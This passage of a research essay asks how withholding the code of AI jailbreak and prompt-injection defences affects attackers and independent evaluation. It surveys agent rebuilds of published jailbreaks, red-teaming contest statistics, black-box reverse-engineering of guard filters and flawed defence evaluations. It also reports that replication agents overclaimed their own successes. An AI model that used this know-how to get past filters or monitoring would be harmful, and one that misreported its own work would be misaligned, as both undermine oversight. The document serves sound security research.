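Scores on a cheaper version of the test, which checks only whether the code looks correct, have since risen a long way. o1 scored 43.4 percent on it in 2025. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7 percent for a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, just ahead of a rival system's 73.5. But code that looks correct may still produce the wrong result. For o1, scores on the cheap version correlated only weakly with scores on the full test (r = 0.48). The line that Starace and colleagues fitted to o1's results was:

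- full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05

If the same line held for the newer system, 73.7 percent would correspond to about 38 percent on the full test.

There is a similar gap in other benchmarks. In *PRBench* (2026), a test on physics papers, the best agent scored 34 percent overall, but no agent got all the way from reading the paper to obtaining the right numbers on any task. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), published in October by the company UniPat AI, has 93 tasks from fields including chemistry, photonics and robotics. Its graders delete the agent's outputs, rerun the agent's code from scratch and score only the new results. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59 percent, but scored above 90 percent, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. Agents often built and ran a plausible model but failed to show that it supported the paper's claim.

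The most direct evidence on the value of released material comes from *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026). *RECLAIM* sorted 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what their authors had released and tested whether agents could reproduce one central result from each, within a set tolerance. The best agent succeeded on 41 percent of papers when the code, data and weights were all available. The best result fell to 27 percent without weights, when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15 percent without code.

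The pattern is plausible, but each group had only 33 or 34 papers. For the strongest agent, the difference between having everything and having no code was statistically clear, but the difference between having and lacking the weights was not. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the best agents available in late 2026 would probably do better in every group.

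When agents had to write the method themselves, their most common mistake was to finish it without checking any part against the numbers in the paper. Successful agents checked each rebuilt component against a published figure before using computing time on it. Most failed attempts stopped with much of their computing budget unused. Agents also misjudged their own work, claiming 128 successes across all 400 attempts, while the graders confirmed 73, including some that the agents had not claimed. For this reason, *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) proposes a workflow in which an agent must record evidence for each result before marking it as replicated.

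Most attempts failed even with the authors' material, sometimes because the agents could not install the software and sometimes because they measured the wrong model. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the text. The code doesn't always show which setting the authors used, but it lets a reader see the discrepancy.

Agents have also made large-scale replication attempts practical. An attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12 on average, or $66 per confirmed success. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* is a set of instructions for agents to test the main claims of every paper at that year's ICML, a leading machine learning conference, whether or not the paper's code had been released. Researchers are also training models specifically for replication. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, describes a relatively small model that directs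 coding agents and did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen in training.

### The same methods with and without code

RECLAIM compares different papers, and those without code may be harder to rebuild for other reasons. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by having agents rebuild the same published jailbreaks twice. They wanted to run the jailbreaks under common conditions to compare how well AI models withstood them.

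The agents built each of five methods twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and its code. Their mean success rate was 66.5 percent without the code and 86.3 percent with it. The original papers reported a mean of 77.0 percent, so an agent with only the text could recover most of the published performance.

The benefit of having the code ranged from about 5 percentage points for one method to almost 50 for another, and was largest for methods with many interacting parts. Fang and colleagues found that the code mainly specified the small decisions described above, such as defaults, prompt formatting, control flow and retries, and seldom added an idea that was missing from the paper.

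The average gain of about 20 points probably overstates what code usually adds, because the team chose the five methods partly for how far their rebuilt versions had exceeded the published results. The full set of 30 methods suggests a smaller difference. The 22 that agents rebuilt with the authors' code averaged about 2 points above the published figures, and the 8 rebuilt from text alone averaged about 4 points below. The two groups contained different methods, so this comparison has the same weakness as RECLAIM's.

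A rebuild took 28 minutes on average across the 30. Most came with code, so this is not the average time for working from a paper alone. It does show that a capable agent needs little time when the method is short and the test is quick.

These figures are a poor guide to defenses. The methods were mostly prompt-based, so the agents needed neither training data nor much computing power, and could correct a wrong guess within minutes. For a guard classifier, a wrong guess about the data mixture may require another training run. The original code is therefore more valuable for defenses, because it prevents wrong guesses, but it is also less sufficient on its own, because it is of limited use without the data and models it was written for. Fang and colleagues suggest a similar system for turning defense papers into working code, but leave it to future work.

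### When the copy can be checked against the original

Agents do best when they can automatically compare their copy with the original. In 2026, several groups tested this by asking agents to write source code for finished programs. SuanNi's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* describes ProgramBench, which gives an agent an executable program and its documentation. The agent cannot see the source code, use tools that would recover it, or go online. GPT-5.5 achieved the benchmark's first perfect pass. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a similar test, MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild whole programs from their behavior and can consult the original as often as they like.

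The agent runs the original program and its own copy on the same input, compares the outputs, changes its copy where they differ and tries again. It can do this without an explanation of the original programmers' choices or a person to judge whether the copy is faithful. If the agent has guessed a default or the order of two steps wrongly, a suitable input will expose the mistake within seconds. An agent working from a paper can check its program only against the few reported results, and many different mistakes could explain why it failed to reproduce one.

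This method shows only that the copy behaves like the original on the inputs someone tried. In MirrorCode, agents usually stopped once the visible tests passed, and 97 percent of attempts ended before the agent had used half its budget.

Agents can even improve on an original when they have a good way of measuring success. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports on FrontierCS 2, a benchmark that Berkeley researchers released in December. The researchers removed the code for the main contribution from the repositories of 48 computer science papers and left the rest. Agents had five hours to write something better, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28. This is much easier than rebuilding a defense from a paper, because the agents had the surrounding code and the researchers had chosen contributions that they could measure against the original.

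Agents have much more trouble without a description of the method. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and the early evidence was that they could not. The test covered only one method, but it suggests that finding the idea may be harder than writing the code. A defense paper published without its code still gives readers the idea.

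A commercial filter reveals more to someone trying to rebuild it than a paper does, but less than a finished program. Outsiders can send it requests and see the results, but they usually cannot see its scores or tell which layer blocked a request. Every request also goes through the company, which can limit their use or change the filter partway through. By contrast, an agent rebuilding an ordinary program can run the original on its own computer for as long as necessary.

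### What is still slow to rebuild

As of late 2026, the prompts, templates and code for prompting-based methods take little time to rebuild. A researcher or attacker with a good coding agent can often have a working version within a day, although it may perform worse than the original. Withholding such code therefore delays both groups only briefly.

An agent can also write training code quickly, but checking it takes longer. The rebuilder has to train the model, compare it with published figures and work out whether any difference comes from a mistake, a missing detail or chance. Most of this work falls to researchers, because they have to convince others that they tested a fair copy. They also need money and hardware. In RECLAIM, only one of 48 attempts on the papers with the largest computing budgets succeeded, although the agents used just 6 percent of the time allowed. Salunkhe and colleagues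 suspect that these papers were also more complicated. A university group might have neither the engineers nor the hardware that a large AI company could assign to such a problem.

Training data is slow to replace when it includes private material, such as attacks collected during a company's own tests. Generated examples are easier to replace, as HaloGuard's developers showed. HaloGuard appeared 17 months after Anthropic's paper, but that gap is a poor measure of the work involved, because its developers may have started long after the paper came out.

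Researchers outside a company cannot test its private weights or live system until the company gives them access, even if better coding agents help them write the code quickly. The live system can have faults of its own, such as Anthropic's 128-token error.

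## How much attackers depend on the code

Attackers can already test inputs against any filter that guards a public product, without seeing its code. How much withholding the code slows them depends on how much they can learn from these tests and how many they can run before someone stops them.

### What each level of knowledge adds

An attacker who knows nothing about a defense can still try attacks that worked elsewhere. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) collected prompt-injection attacks on an AI email assistant through a public contest, then ran them unchanged on models that the contest had not included. The attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 47 percent on GPT-5 mini and 23 percent on GPT-5. These tests covered the models alone, without a separate filter.

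An attacker who knows that a defense exists can prepare for it. A company can rarely hide that its chatbot has a filter, because blocked requests reveal it, and many companies announce their filters anyway.

The published method is more useful to an attacker than the code. It tells the attacker what kind of signal the defense relies on and what it was trained to recognize, so the attacker can skip approaches the defense already covers. Nasr and colleagues identify only one of the twelve defenses they attacked as proprietary. They got past one of the others 76 percent of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of its paper and implementation. Evidence that separates the value of the code from the value of the paper is harder to find.

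The code adds the exact settings, the templates and the order of the steps, but a coding agent can guess many of these from the paper. The code mainly helps an attacker build a closer copy of the defense to practice on, and the attacker still needs training data, a base model and a training run. Attackers can also build a copy without the code. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) built approximate copies of hidden filters from the filters' responses alone.

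An attacker with the weights has the defense itself and can test as many inputs as they like without the owner knowing. They may also be able to test each layer of the defense separately, which McKenzie and colleagues treat as a different advantage from seeing inside a layer.

### Contests without the code

Several public contests have tested what attackers can do with black-box access. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes one held at a machine learning security conference. Teams built 44 defenses to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret string. The organizers told the attacking teams nothing about how these defenses worked, but let them practice on each one before the scored round. Attackers got past each of the 44 at least once. They often assumed, correctly, that other teams had built defenses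 much like their own. When a defense is made of familiar parts, attackers can guess how it works without documentation.

Gray Swan has since run much larger contests with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one from March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models without knowing which model they faced. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later one with 13 models. Participants could see the conversation their text would appear in and knew which harmful action they had to cause, but the organizers again hid the models' names. Participants got past every model in both contests.

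The participants in LLMail-Inject knew more about the defenses. The organizers told them which defenses were running and pointed them to public descriptions, papers and, in some cases, trained models, but withheld the system prompt and some exact settings.

| Contest | What attackers knew about the target | Attackers | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Nothing about the defense | 65 teams | 137,063 | 5,461 (4.0%) |
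| Abdelnabi and colleagues | The defenses and how they worked | 839 people | 461,640 | About 3,000 of the 370,724 in the first phase (0.8%) |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | The scenario, but not the model's name | Almost 2,000 people | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 (3.4%) |
| Dziemian and colleagues | The conversation, but not the model's name | 464 people | 271,588 | 8,648 (3.2%) |

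These figures show that people can break many defenses without the code. They don't measure how much faster attackers would have been with it, because no contest included a comparison group that had the code.

The contests were also easier than serious misuse in some ways. Participants usually needed to cause only one forbidden action in one scenario, far less than a universal jailbreak achieves. They got quick feedback, and LLMail-Inject did not penalize failed attempts. Dziemian and colleagues point out that real attackers would know less about the conversation and the agent's tools, and regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

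LLMail-Inject allows a rough comparison between closed and open defenses. One of its defenses was a Microsoft classifier that flags prompt injections in text. Microsoft has never released it. The organizers later released the other defenses in full, including TaskTracker, which detects changes in a model's internal activations, and an "LLM judge", a language model prompted to spot attacks.

The closed classifier was the weakest of these three defenses. In the scenario where attackers had to extract a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60 percent of the teams that tried got past the classifier, compared with 44 percent for TaskTracker and 32 percent for the judge. Across the first phase, successful teams needed an average of 89 attempts to beat the classifier, 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. The number of attempts varied widely, and a few teams needed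 thousands.

A lenient threshold might explain some of the classifier's poor performance, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. On a sample of 1,000 real office emails, the classifier raised no false alarms, while TaskTracker and the judge wrongly flagged between 4 and 6 percent. After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues compared all three at settings that produced no false alarms on a set of harmless emails. The classifier caught 60 percent of the first phase's attacks, TaskTracker 76 percent and the judge 99 percent. The three defenses work in different ways, so this doesn't show that secrecy weakened the classifier. But any protection secrecy gave it was too small to make up for its weaker design.

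Defenders did better in the second phase. The organizers improved the defenses using what they had learned from the first phase, and nobody got past all of them together when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant. Attackers still knew in general how the defenses worked. The organizers changed too many things at once to say which helped, and fewer people took part. The combined defenses also raised false alarms on 10 percent of the office emails, which would be too many for most products.

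According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan repeated its prompt-injection contest several times between late 2025 and August 2026 and now has a three-week bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. The companies that sponsor such contests evidently expect outsiders to find weaknesses without the code.

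### When attempts are scarce

The contests made attempts nearly free, but on a real product each one carries some risk. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs on average:

- attempts per success = 1 / p

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5, or about one success in 200 attempts, to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about one in 12. If a company banned an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker would use up about ten accounts for each success against Claude, but would often need only one against Gemini. This is a simplification, because skilled attackers do better than average and some scenarios are much harder than others. In the contest, however, successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of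 attacks.

Attackers who have a private stand-in for the live system can do most of their practice without an account. The code is therefore more useful to them when the company limits and monitors attempts on the live system. If the company does neither, attackers can practice on the product itself, and withholding the code protects very little.

The strongest evidence that secrecy helps comes from the extreme case, in which the attacker gets one attempt. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, which attackers can fool with changes too small for a person to notice. Some of the classifiers were "defended", mostly by training them to withstand altered images. In each attack, the attacker prepared an altered image on a stand-in model and then submitted it to the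 target once.

Attackers did better when the stand-in and the target were both defended or both undefended. The table gives the average share of images that the target misclassified. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten categories, and ImageNet is a larger, more varied set with a thousand categories. The ranges cover three defended stand-ins.

| Target | No attack | Undefended stand-in | Defended stand-in | Smallest gain from matching |
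|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 20.7–28.2% | 49.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 19.4–21.3% | 4.6 points |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 29.6–32.4% | 25.1 points |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 31.8–32.7% | 1.7 points |

The gains against defended targets matter more here, since the question is how to protect a defense. The average gain looks small, but some attacks gained much more. The best attack on CIFAR-10 raised the error rate of defended targets by 3.4 points with an undefended stand-in and by 17.2 points with a defended one.

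These gaps measure the cost to an attacker of guessing wrong. An attacker who has to guess would presumably guess well, so Fenaux and colleagues modeled the choice as a game. The defender chooses whether to use a defended model, and the attacker chooses whether to use a defended stand-in. They compared the attacker's results when the defender hides the choice and when the defender reveals it first:

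- cost of openness = target's error rate (choice revealed) − target's error rate (choice hidden)

With one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet, an undefended target gets 58.16 percent of images wrong if the stand-in is also undefended and 34.84 percent if it is defended. A defended target gets 30.01 and 36.41 percent wrong. A defender who reveals the choice should therefore always use a defended model, and the attacker will match it and get 36.41 percent. A defender who hides the choice can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model, so that the attacker cannot be sure of matching. Let q be the probability of doing so. The best q makes the attacker's two options equally good:

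- 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07 percent. Openness thus costs the defender 0.34 percentage points.

Openness helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image set, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, openness made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

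The game could not have shown that openness helps because, as Fenaux and colleagues acknowledge, a defender who has to reveal a definite choice can never do better in it than one who keeps the choice hidden. The informative result is therefore how much the defender lost by revealing the choice. The loss was small because a sensible attacker already expects a defense and prepares for one. The defender could also announce the value of q, the policy behind the choice, without losing anything, as long as the attacker doesn't know which model is in use at the time.

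The study has little direct bearing on jailbreak filters. It covered image models, and the attacker could not send trial inputs and learn from the results, whereas chatbot users can. The attacker also did not know whether a defense existed, but Anthropic and others have disclosed that their products have defenses. The winning strategy would be impractical for a company, which would have to leave its filter off about a fifth of the time to gain a third of a percentage point.

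The study also did not test what an attacker would gain from the defense's code, but one result suggests that close knowledge of a defense may matter less than expected. Fenaux and colleagues compared defended stand-ins of varying strength and found no consistent link between a stand-in's strength and the success of attacks prepared on it. The attacker needed a defended stand-in, but it did not have to be a particularly good one. This may not hold for language models.

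### Which attackers the missing code holds up

Most casual users could do nothing with a filter's training code. They are limited by skill and patience, and they rely largely on jailbreaks that other people have found. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzed a ten-day contest run by HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box, with 217 active players and 11 tasks. About 98 percent of the active players solved the easiest task, but only 34 percent solved the hardest. The first figure is inflated because players counted as active only after solving at least one task. Of all 504 people who registered, about 42 percent solved the easiest task.

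Of the 124 players who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved the hardest one, compared with one of the other 93. A layered defense is enough of an obstacle for the less skilled group, whether or not its code is public. An account ban should also discourage them, since few would go to much trouble to get around it.

Skilled hobbyists win these contests, and a few of them can have a large effect. Dziemian and colleagues found that a single participant had submitted a family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Withholding code probably affects such people most, because they could make good use of it. They manage without it when they can keep trying without penalty. On a product that bans suspicious accounts, they run out of attempts before they succeed, so a private stand-in to test attacks on would be valuable. But many could build one from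 the paper with a coding agent, so the delay may be only days or weeks of work. Many would also rather report a weakness for a reward than exploit it.

The contests are much weaker evidence about criminal groups, who have no reason to enter. A group with money can buy more accounts and spread its attempts across them, which weakens bans and query limits. The company then depends on monitoring that can connect the accounts. Criminals also want a return on their effort and usually don't care which model they use, so if one company's filter is hard to get past, they can try another's. The 17-fold difference in success rates between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that switching could save them far more work than obtaining the stronger system's code. Switching would not help if they needed an ability that only the best-protected models have.

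A state could assign engineers to rebuild a defense from its paper and pay for the training runs, so missing code should delay it less than any other attacker. It could also use many identities to avoid bans. It cannot easily rebuild a private model that was very expensive to train, so it may try to steal the weights instead. Against a state, the security of the company's computers matters more than whether it publishes its code. There is little public evidence on how states attack these filters, so this is an inference from their resources.

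Monitoring and account limits stop most attackers before the lack of code does. Withholding the code adds protection mainly against people who have the skill to use it but not the resources to replace it, and who are targeting a company that watches for repeated attempts.

### Code and weights

Releasing a filter's weights helps an attacker much more than releasing its training code. The weights give the attacker an exact copy to practice on, while the code only lets them train a similar filter.

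Releasing the weights of the main model has an even larger effect. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out a separate filter, and nobody can ban their account, limit their queries or monitor their conversations. A defense inside the model comes with the weights, but attackers can then inspect it as closely as they like, as researchers did with circuit breakers.

The weights of one model may also help people attack another, depending on how similar the two are. Dziemian and colleagues tested this after their contest by trying the attacks that had succeeded on each model on all the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. CAISI, the US government's center for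 testing AI, notes the same asymmetry in its summary of the research, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. So an attacker who practices on a weak open model may learn little that works on a strong closed one.

This test probably understates how much access to weights helps attackers, because participants had attacked Qwen through the contest website without using its weights. The result also depends on which model serves as the stand-in. Attacks developed against Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10 percent of the time on Opus. This may be partly because Sonnet was itself hard to attack, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. A company that published a filter's training code but kept all its models private would show attackers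 how the filter was trained without giving them a similar model to test attacks on. Releasing the weights of a smaller model from the same family might help attackers more, even without the filter's code.

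## What independent checking loses without the code

Checking a published defense usually takes four steps. A researcher runs the defense to see whether it gives the reported numbers, and reads the code for anything that might make it look stronger than it is. The researcher then designs an adaptive test and compares the defense with others under the same conditions. The table shows how much of this is still possible without the code and weights.

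| Step | With the code and weights | With only the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defense | The researcher sees whether the published numbers appear | Impossible |
| Read the code | The researcher can find errors in the defense and in its makers' tests | The researcher may notice implausible results, but can only guess at the cause |
| Design an adaptive test | The researcher can attack the real defense and see why an attack fails | The researcher has to attack a rebuilt copy, or the live product if there is one |
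| Compare with other defenses | All of them face the same inputs, with thresholds that refuse equally few harmless requests | Published figures come from different tests, so the comparison may mean little |

Reading the code matters because a flawed test can make a weak defense look strong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that attacks very often fail only because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them. For example, if a test program cuts long prompts short, an attack may fail because half of it never reached the model, not because the filter stopped it. A researcher with the code can find the line that shortens the prompts, but someone with only the paper sees a low attack success rate, which a good filter would also produce.

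### When a rebuilt copy breaks

If a university group rebuilds a company's filter from the paper describing it and an attack gets past the copy, the company can reply that the group used the wrong training data or threshold, and that the real filter would have blocked the attack. The group can't show otherwise without the real filter. If the copy withstands every attack, the group has learned that the method can work, but the company's own filter may still have a fault that the copy lacks. This is why FAR.AI's stand-in for Anthropic's filter could not settle the original claim.

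*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares defenses for AI models that read images as well as text, but it leaves out ReCon, the most direct competitor to the defense it proposes, because ReCon has no public code. ReCon's developers report that it cut attack success on one model from 47.94 percent to 1.78 percent. To include it, Zhang, Wang and colleagues would have had to rebuild its detector, choose the data for setting the threshold, and then compare the result with their own defense. If ReCon had done badly, nobody could have told whether the method or the rebuild was at fault. Leaving it out and explaining why was fair to ReCon's developers, but it also spared ReCon a comparison that other defenses had to face.

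A simple calculation shows how much of a test's value this ambiguity removes. Let f be the chance that a rebuilt copy is faithful where it matters, d the chance that a tester finds a weakness that is there, and u the chance that an unfaithful copy breaks whatever the original is like. Then:

- chance of a break if the original is weak = f × d + (1 − f) × u
- chance of a break if the original is sound = (1 − f) × u

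Suppose, for illustration, that f and d are both 0.5 and u is 0.8. The copy then breaks 65 percent of the time if the original is weak and 40 percent of the time if it is sound. For someone who initially thought the two equally likely, a break should raise the estimated chance that the original is weak from 50 to 62 percent. When the original is tested directly, f is 1 and a sound defense never breaks, so a single break shows that the defense is weak.

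Surviving a test is weak evidence that a defense works. It lowers the chance that the original is weak from 50 percent to 37 percent if the tester had a copy, and to 33 percent if the tester had the original. On these numbers, withholding the code makes a large difference when the defense is bad, because it removes the test that would have exposed the weakness. A good defense loses little, since even a test of the original could not have proved it good.

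It is hard to know how often a rebuild goes wrong, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from their own work. Before submitting their paper, they compared every attack and defense they had implemented, line by line, with the published descriptions and reference code. Four attacks and two defenses differed from the originals. The group corrected all six and repeated 76 sets of measurements.

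The corrections changed little. Of the 36 affected comparisons, 35 stayed statistically indistinguishable from their earlier values, although two of the paper's claims became stronger or weaker. An imperfect rebuild can therefore still lead to the right conclusion, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues could establish this only because they had reference code to compare with. Someone who rebuilt ReCon from its paper alone could not tell how much the copy differed from the original, or whether the differences mattered.

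### The record of image-classifier defenses

Researchers have the most experience checking defenses in an older field, which tries to protect image classifiers against altered images. By 2019, other researchers had quickly shown that most of the proposed defenses did not work as claimed. In response, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote guidance asking authors to publish both their full source code and their trained models.

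Carlini and colleagues gave several reasons for releasing a defense's code and trained model. Even a careful evaluation can have a subtle flaw, and outsiders are much more likely to look for it if they have the code. A conference paper of about eight pages often has no room for every detail of a defense, so the code serves as the definitive description. Some researchers can't afford to train the model, and a model that differs from the one in the paper is much less useful because its results may not match the published ones. Carlini and colleagues also asked for a simple script that runs the whole defense on a single input, because researchers tend to write code that gets through a large test quickly, which is harder for a newcomer to follow.

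One of the few figures for how much time missing code adds comes from a study of defenses from a 2018 machine learning conference, in which researchers spent five times as long re-implementing the defenses as testing them. At that ratio, a check that takes one week with working code takes six weeks without it. Coding agents have probably reduced the ratio a good deal since then, but less for defenses that need long training runs or private data.

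The guidance from Carlini and colleagues allows some secrecy, much as cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. A guard classifier's training method is hard to replace, since a company whose method leaked would have to develop and train something different. A blocking threshold is easier to change, but an attacker may be able to estimate it by watching which requests get through.

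In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. Nearly all thirteen papers had included adaptive tests, in which researchers try to break their own defense, while almost no defense papers had done so in 2017. The problem was therefore not carelessness but that the researchers had run these tests in the wrong way.

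Tramèr and colleagues looked for possible weaknesses in each defense by reading the paper and then the source code, which they had for all thirteen, either from a public release or on request. Afterwards they offered every group of authors their attack code or the altered images. Twelve groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. The authors could check the attacks on their own defenses, which probably helped produce this agreement. If Tramèr and colleagues had attacked rebuilt copies instead, each group could have blamed the copy for the attack's success.

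Every defense in the study came with code, so the study does not measure how much the code contributed. The thirteen defenses are also not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas. Each was presented as able to withstand an attacker who knew everything about it, whereas a company that keeps its filter private usually claims less.

### SABRE

The later case of SABRE, a defense for image classifiers, shows what the code can reveal and what can happen when the trained model is missing. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference, accepted SABRE for 2024. SABRE's developers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29 percent to 11 percent.

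Some of the published results looked impossible. On a set of speech recordings, for example, the defended model was about 84 percent accurate normally and about 96 percent accurate under one of the attacks. The developers explained that SABRE removes noise, which ordinary data also contain. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, instead traced the results to an error in the published evaluation code that had weakened the attacks used to test the defense. After Carlini corrected one line, accuracy under attack fell to zero.

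SABRE's developers accepted this result but released a changed version, and Carlini tested that too. By June 2024 there had been four versions.

| Version of the code | Developers' account of it | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack, in Carlini's test |
|---|---|---|
| First | The defense in the paper | 0% |
| Second | Restores a step that they had considered too minor to describe | 0%, on a model that Carlini trained |
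| Third | Corrects the code and comes with a trained model | 0% |
| Fourth | Removes the restored step and matches the original experiments | 4% |

The developers could not supply a trained model for the second version, so Carlini trained one with their code. The developers replied that the change was incomplete for these images and that the defense needed a different adjustment. A rebuilt copy invites the same kind of dispute, but this one arose even though the code was public. It ended when the developers released their own trained model with the third version, which Carlini broke the same day.

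Running the code also let Carlini check the claim that the fourth version matched the original experiments. With the developers' own test and model, it gave 100 percent accuracy under attack, but their paper had reported 93 percent, so it could not have been the version used for the paper. Carlini's account is the only source for the later exchanges, although his paper prints the developers' reply to its main criticisms of their evaluation.

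A reader with only the paper could have suspected that something was wrong with SABRE, as Carlini did, but could not have identified the faulty line of code. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, says more generally that it is hard to find exactly where a study went wrong without its code and data.

### Faults in the test program

Published figures depend on the test program as well as the defense. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied a basic question about guard classifiers: when a protected system refuses a harmful request, was it the guard or the main model that refused? In their tests, a blocked request produced a fixed message, so they could count the two kinds of refusal separately:

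- guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

In one test on 100 disguised harmful requests, the guard blocked 28 and the model refused another 34, so the guard accounted for 45 percent of the requests stopped. In another version of the test, the program gave the guard the plain request behind each disguise. The guard then blocked 98 requests, or 99 percent of those stopped, and attack success fell to 1 percent. A guard in a real product would never receive the plain request, but an ordinary table of results would describe both tests the same way.

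The group traced the problem to the released code of one defense, which had a single field for the prompt, so it could not distinguish what an attacker sent from what the attacker wanted. They then read a widely used benchmark and the code that four other teams had released for their tests. The benchmark stored the plain and disguised requests side by side without marking which was which. One team's program stored the plain request in every record but never used it. Another team's program kept the two apart and documented the difference.

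Zhang, Guan and colleagues did not find that any of these teams had published an inflated figure. They describe the problem as a structural hazard and confirmed it only in their own measurements. They had to read the code both to find the hazard and to clear the other teams. A company that withholds its test program cannot be cleared this way, even if it did everything right.

### Released code often does not run

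Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone else can use it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to run image-classifier defenses from 211 papers with public code for *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can attack such defenses. After a few hours of work on each paper, they had succeeded with 46, or 22 percent. Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, and the team stresses that a failure to run does not mean a paper is wrong.

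Their search started from 1,652 papers, and missing code explains only part of the drop to 211, so 211 of 1,652 is not the share of defense papers that release code. A language model selected the 1,652, and the team deliberately let it include many papers that might not describe a defense. They also dropped defenses that closely resembled others on the list, even when the code was available.

The condition of the code mattered to the agents too. One agent broke 75 percent of 24 defenses that Google had rewritten as simple teaching exercises, but only 13 percent of a different set in their original research code. The comparison is rough because the defenses differed. Agents have also improved greatly since early 2025 and would probably get more of the research code to run today.

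Security research has a similar record. For *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking machine learning papers that four top security conferences had published between 2013 and 2022. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026), which reused their data, reports that 298 of the 744 papers (40 percent) came with code or other material. It also reports that Olszewski's team got 46 percent of these packages to run, and that 20 percent gave the published results. If the 20 percent refers to all 298, the team reproduced the results of about 60 papers, or 8 percent of the 744.

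These papers covered machine learning in security generally, not only defenses for AI models. The low success rate also partly reflects the age of the software, since a program that ran in 2014 may need libraries that no longer exist. AI agents can do some of the work of getting old programs to run, but the agent Heye and colleagues built succeeded with only 28 percent of the packages that people had been able to run.

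Help from the authors does not always solve the problem. *REFORMS* describes a team that spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers, exchanged dozens of emails with the authors, and eventually succeeded with seven. Even code that independent evaluators have already used to reproduce a paper's main claims can be hard for the next person to reuse. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 such packages, and *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (2026), an account from ISI, where the study took place, reports significant room for improvement.

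Code that will not run is still useful because people can read it. It shows many of the small decisions that a paper leaves unspecified, and the calculations behind its results. The search through other teams' test programs for a hidden flaw also relied on reading the code.

### How a defense without code passes review

Machine learning conferences have encouraged authors to share code for years. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes how NeurIPS introduced a code submission policy in 2019, together with a reproducibility checklist and a challenge in which researchers tried to reproduce papers. But the policy does not require authors to submit their code.

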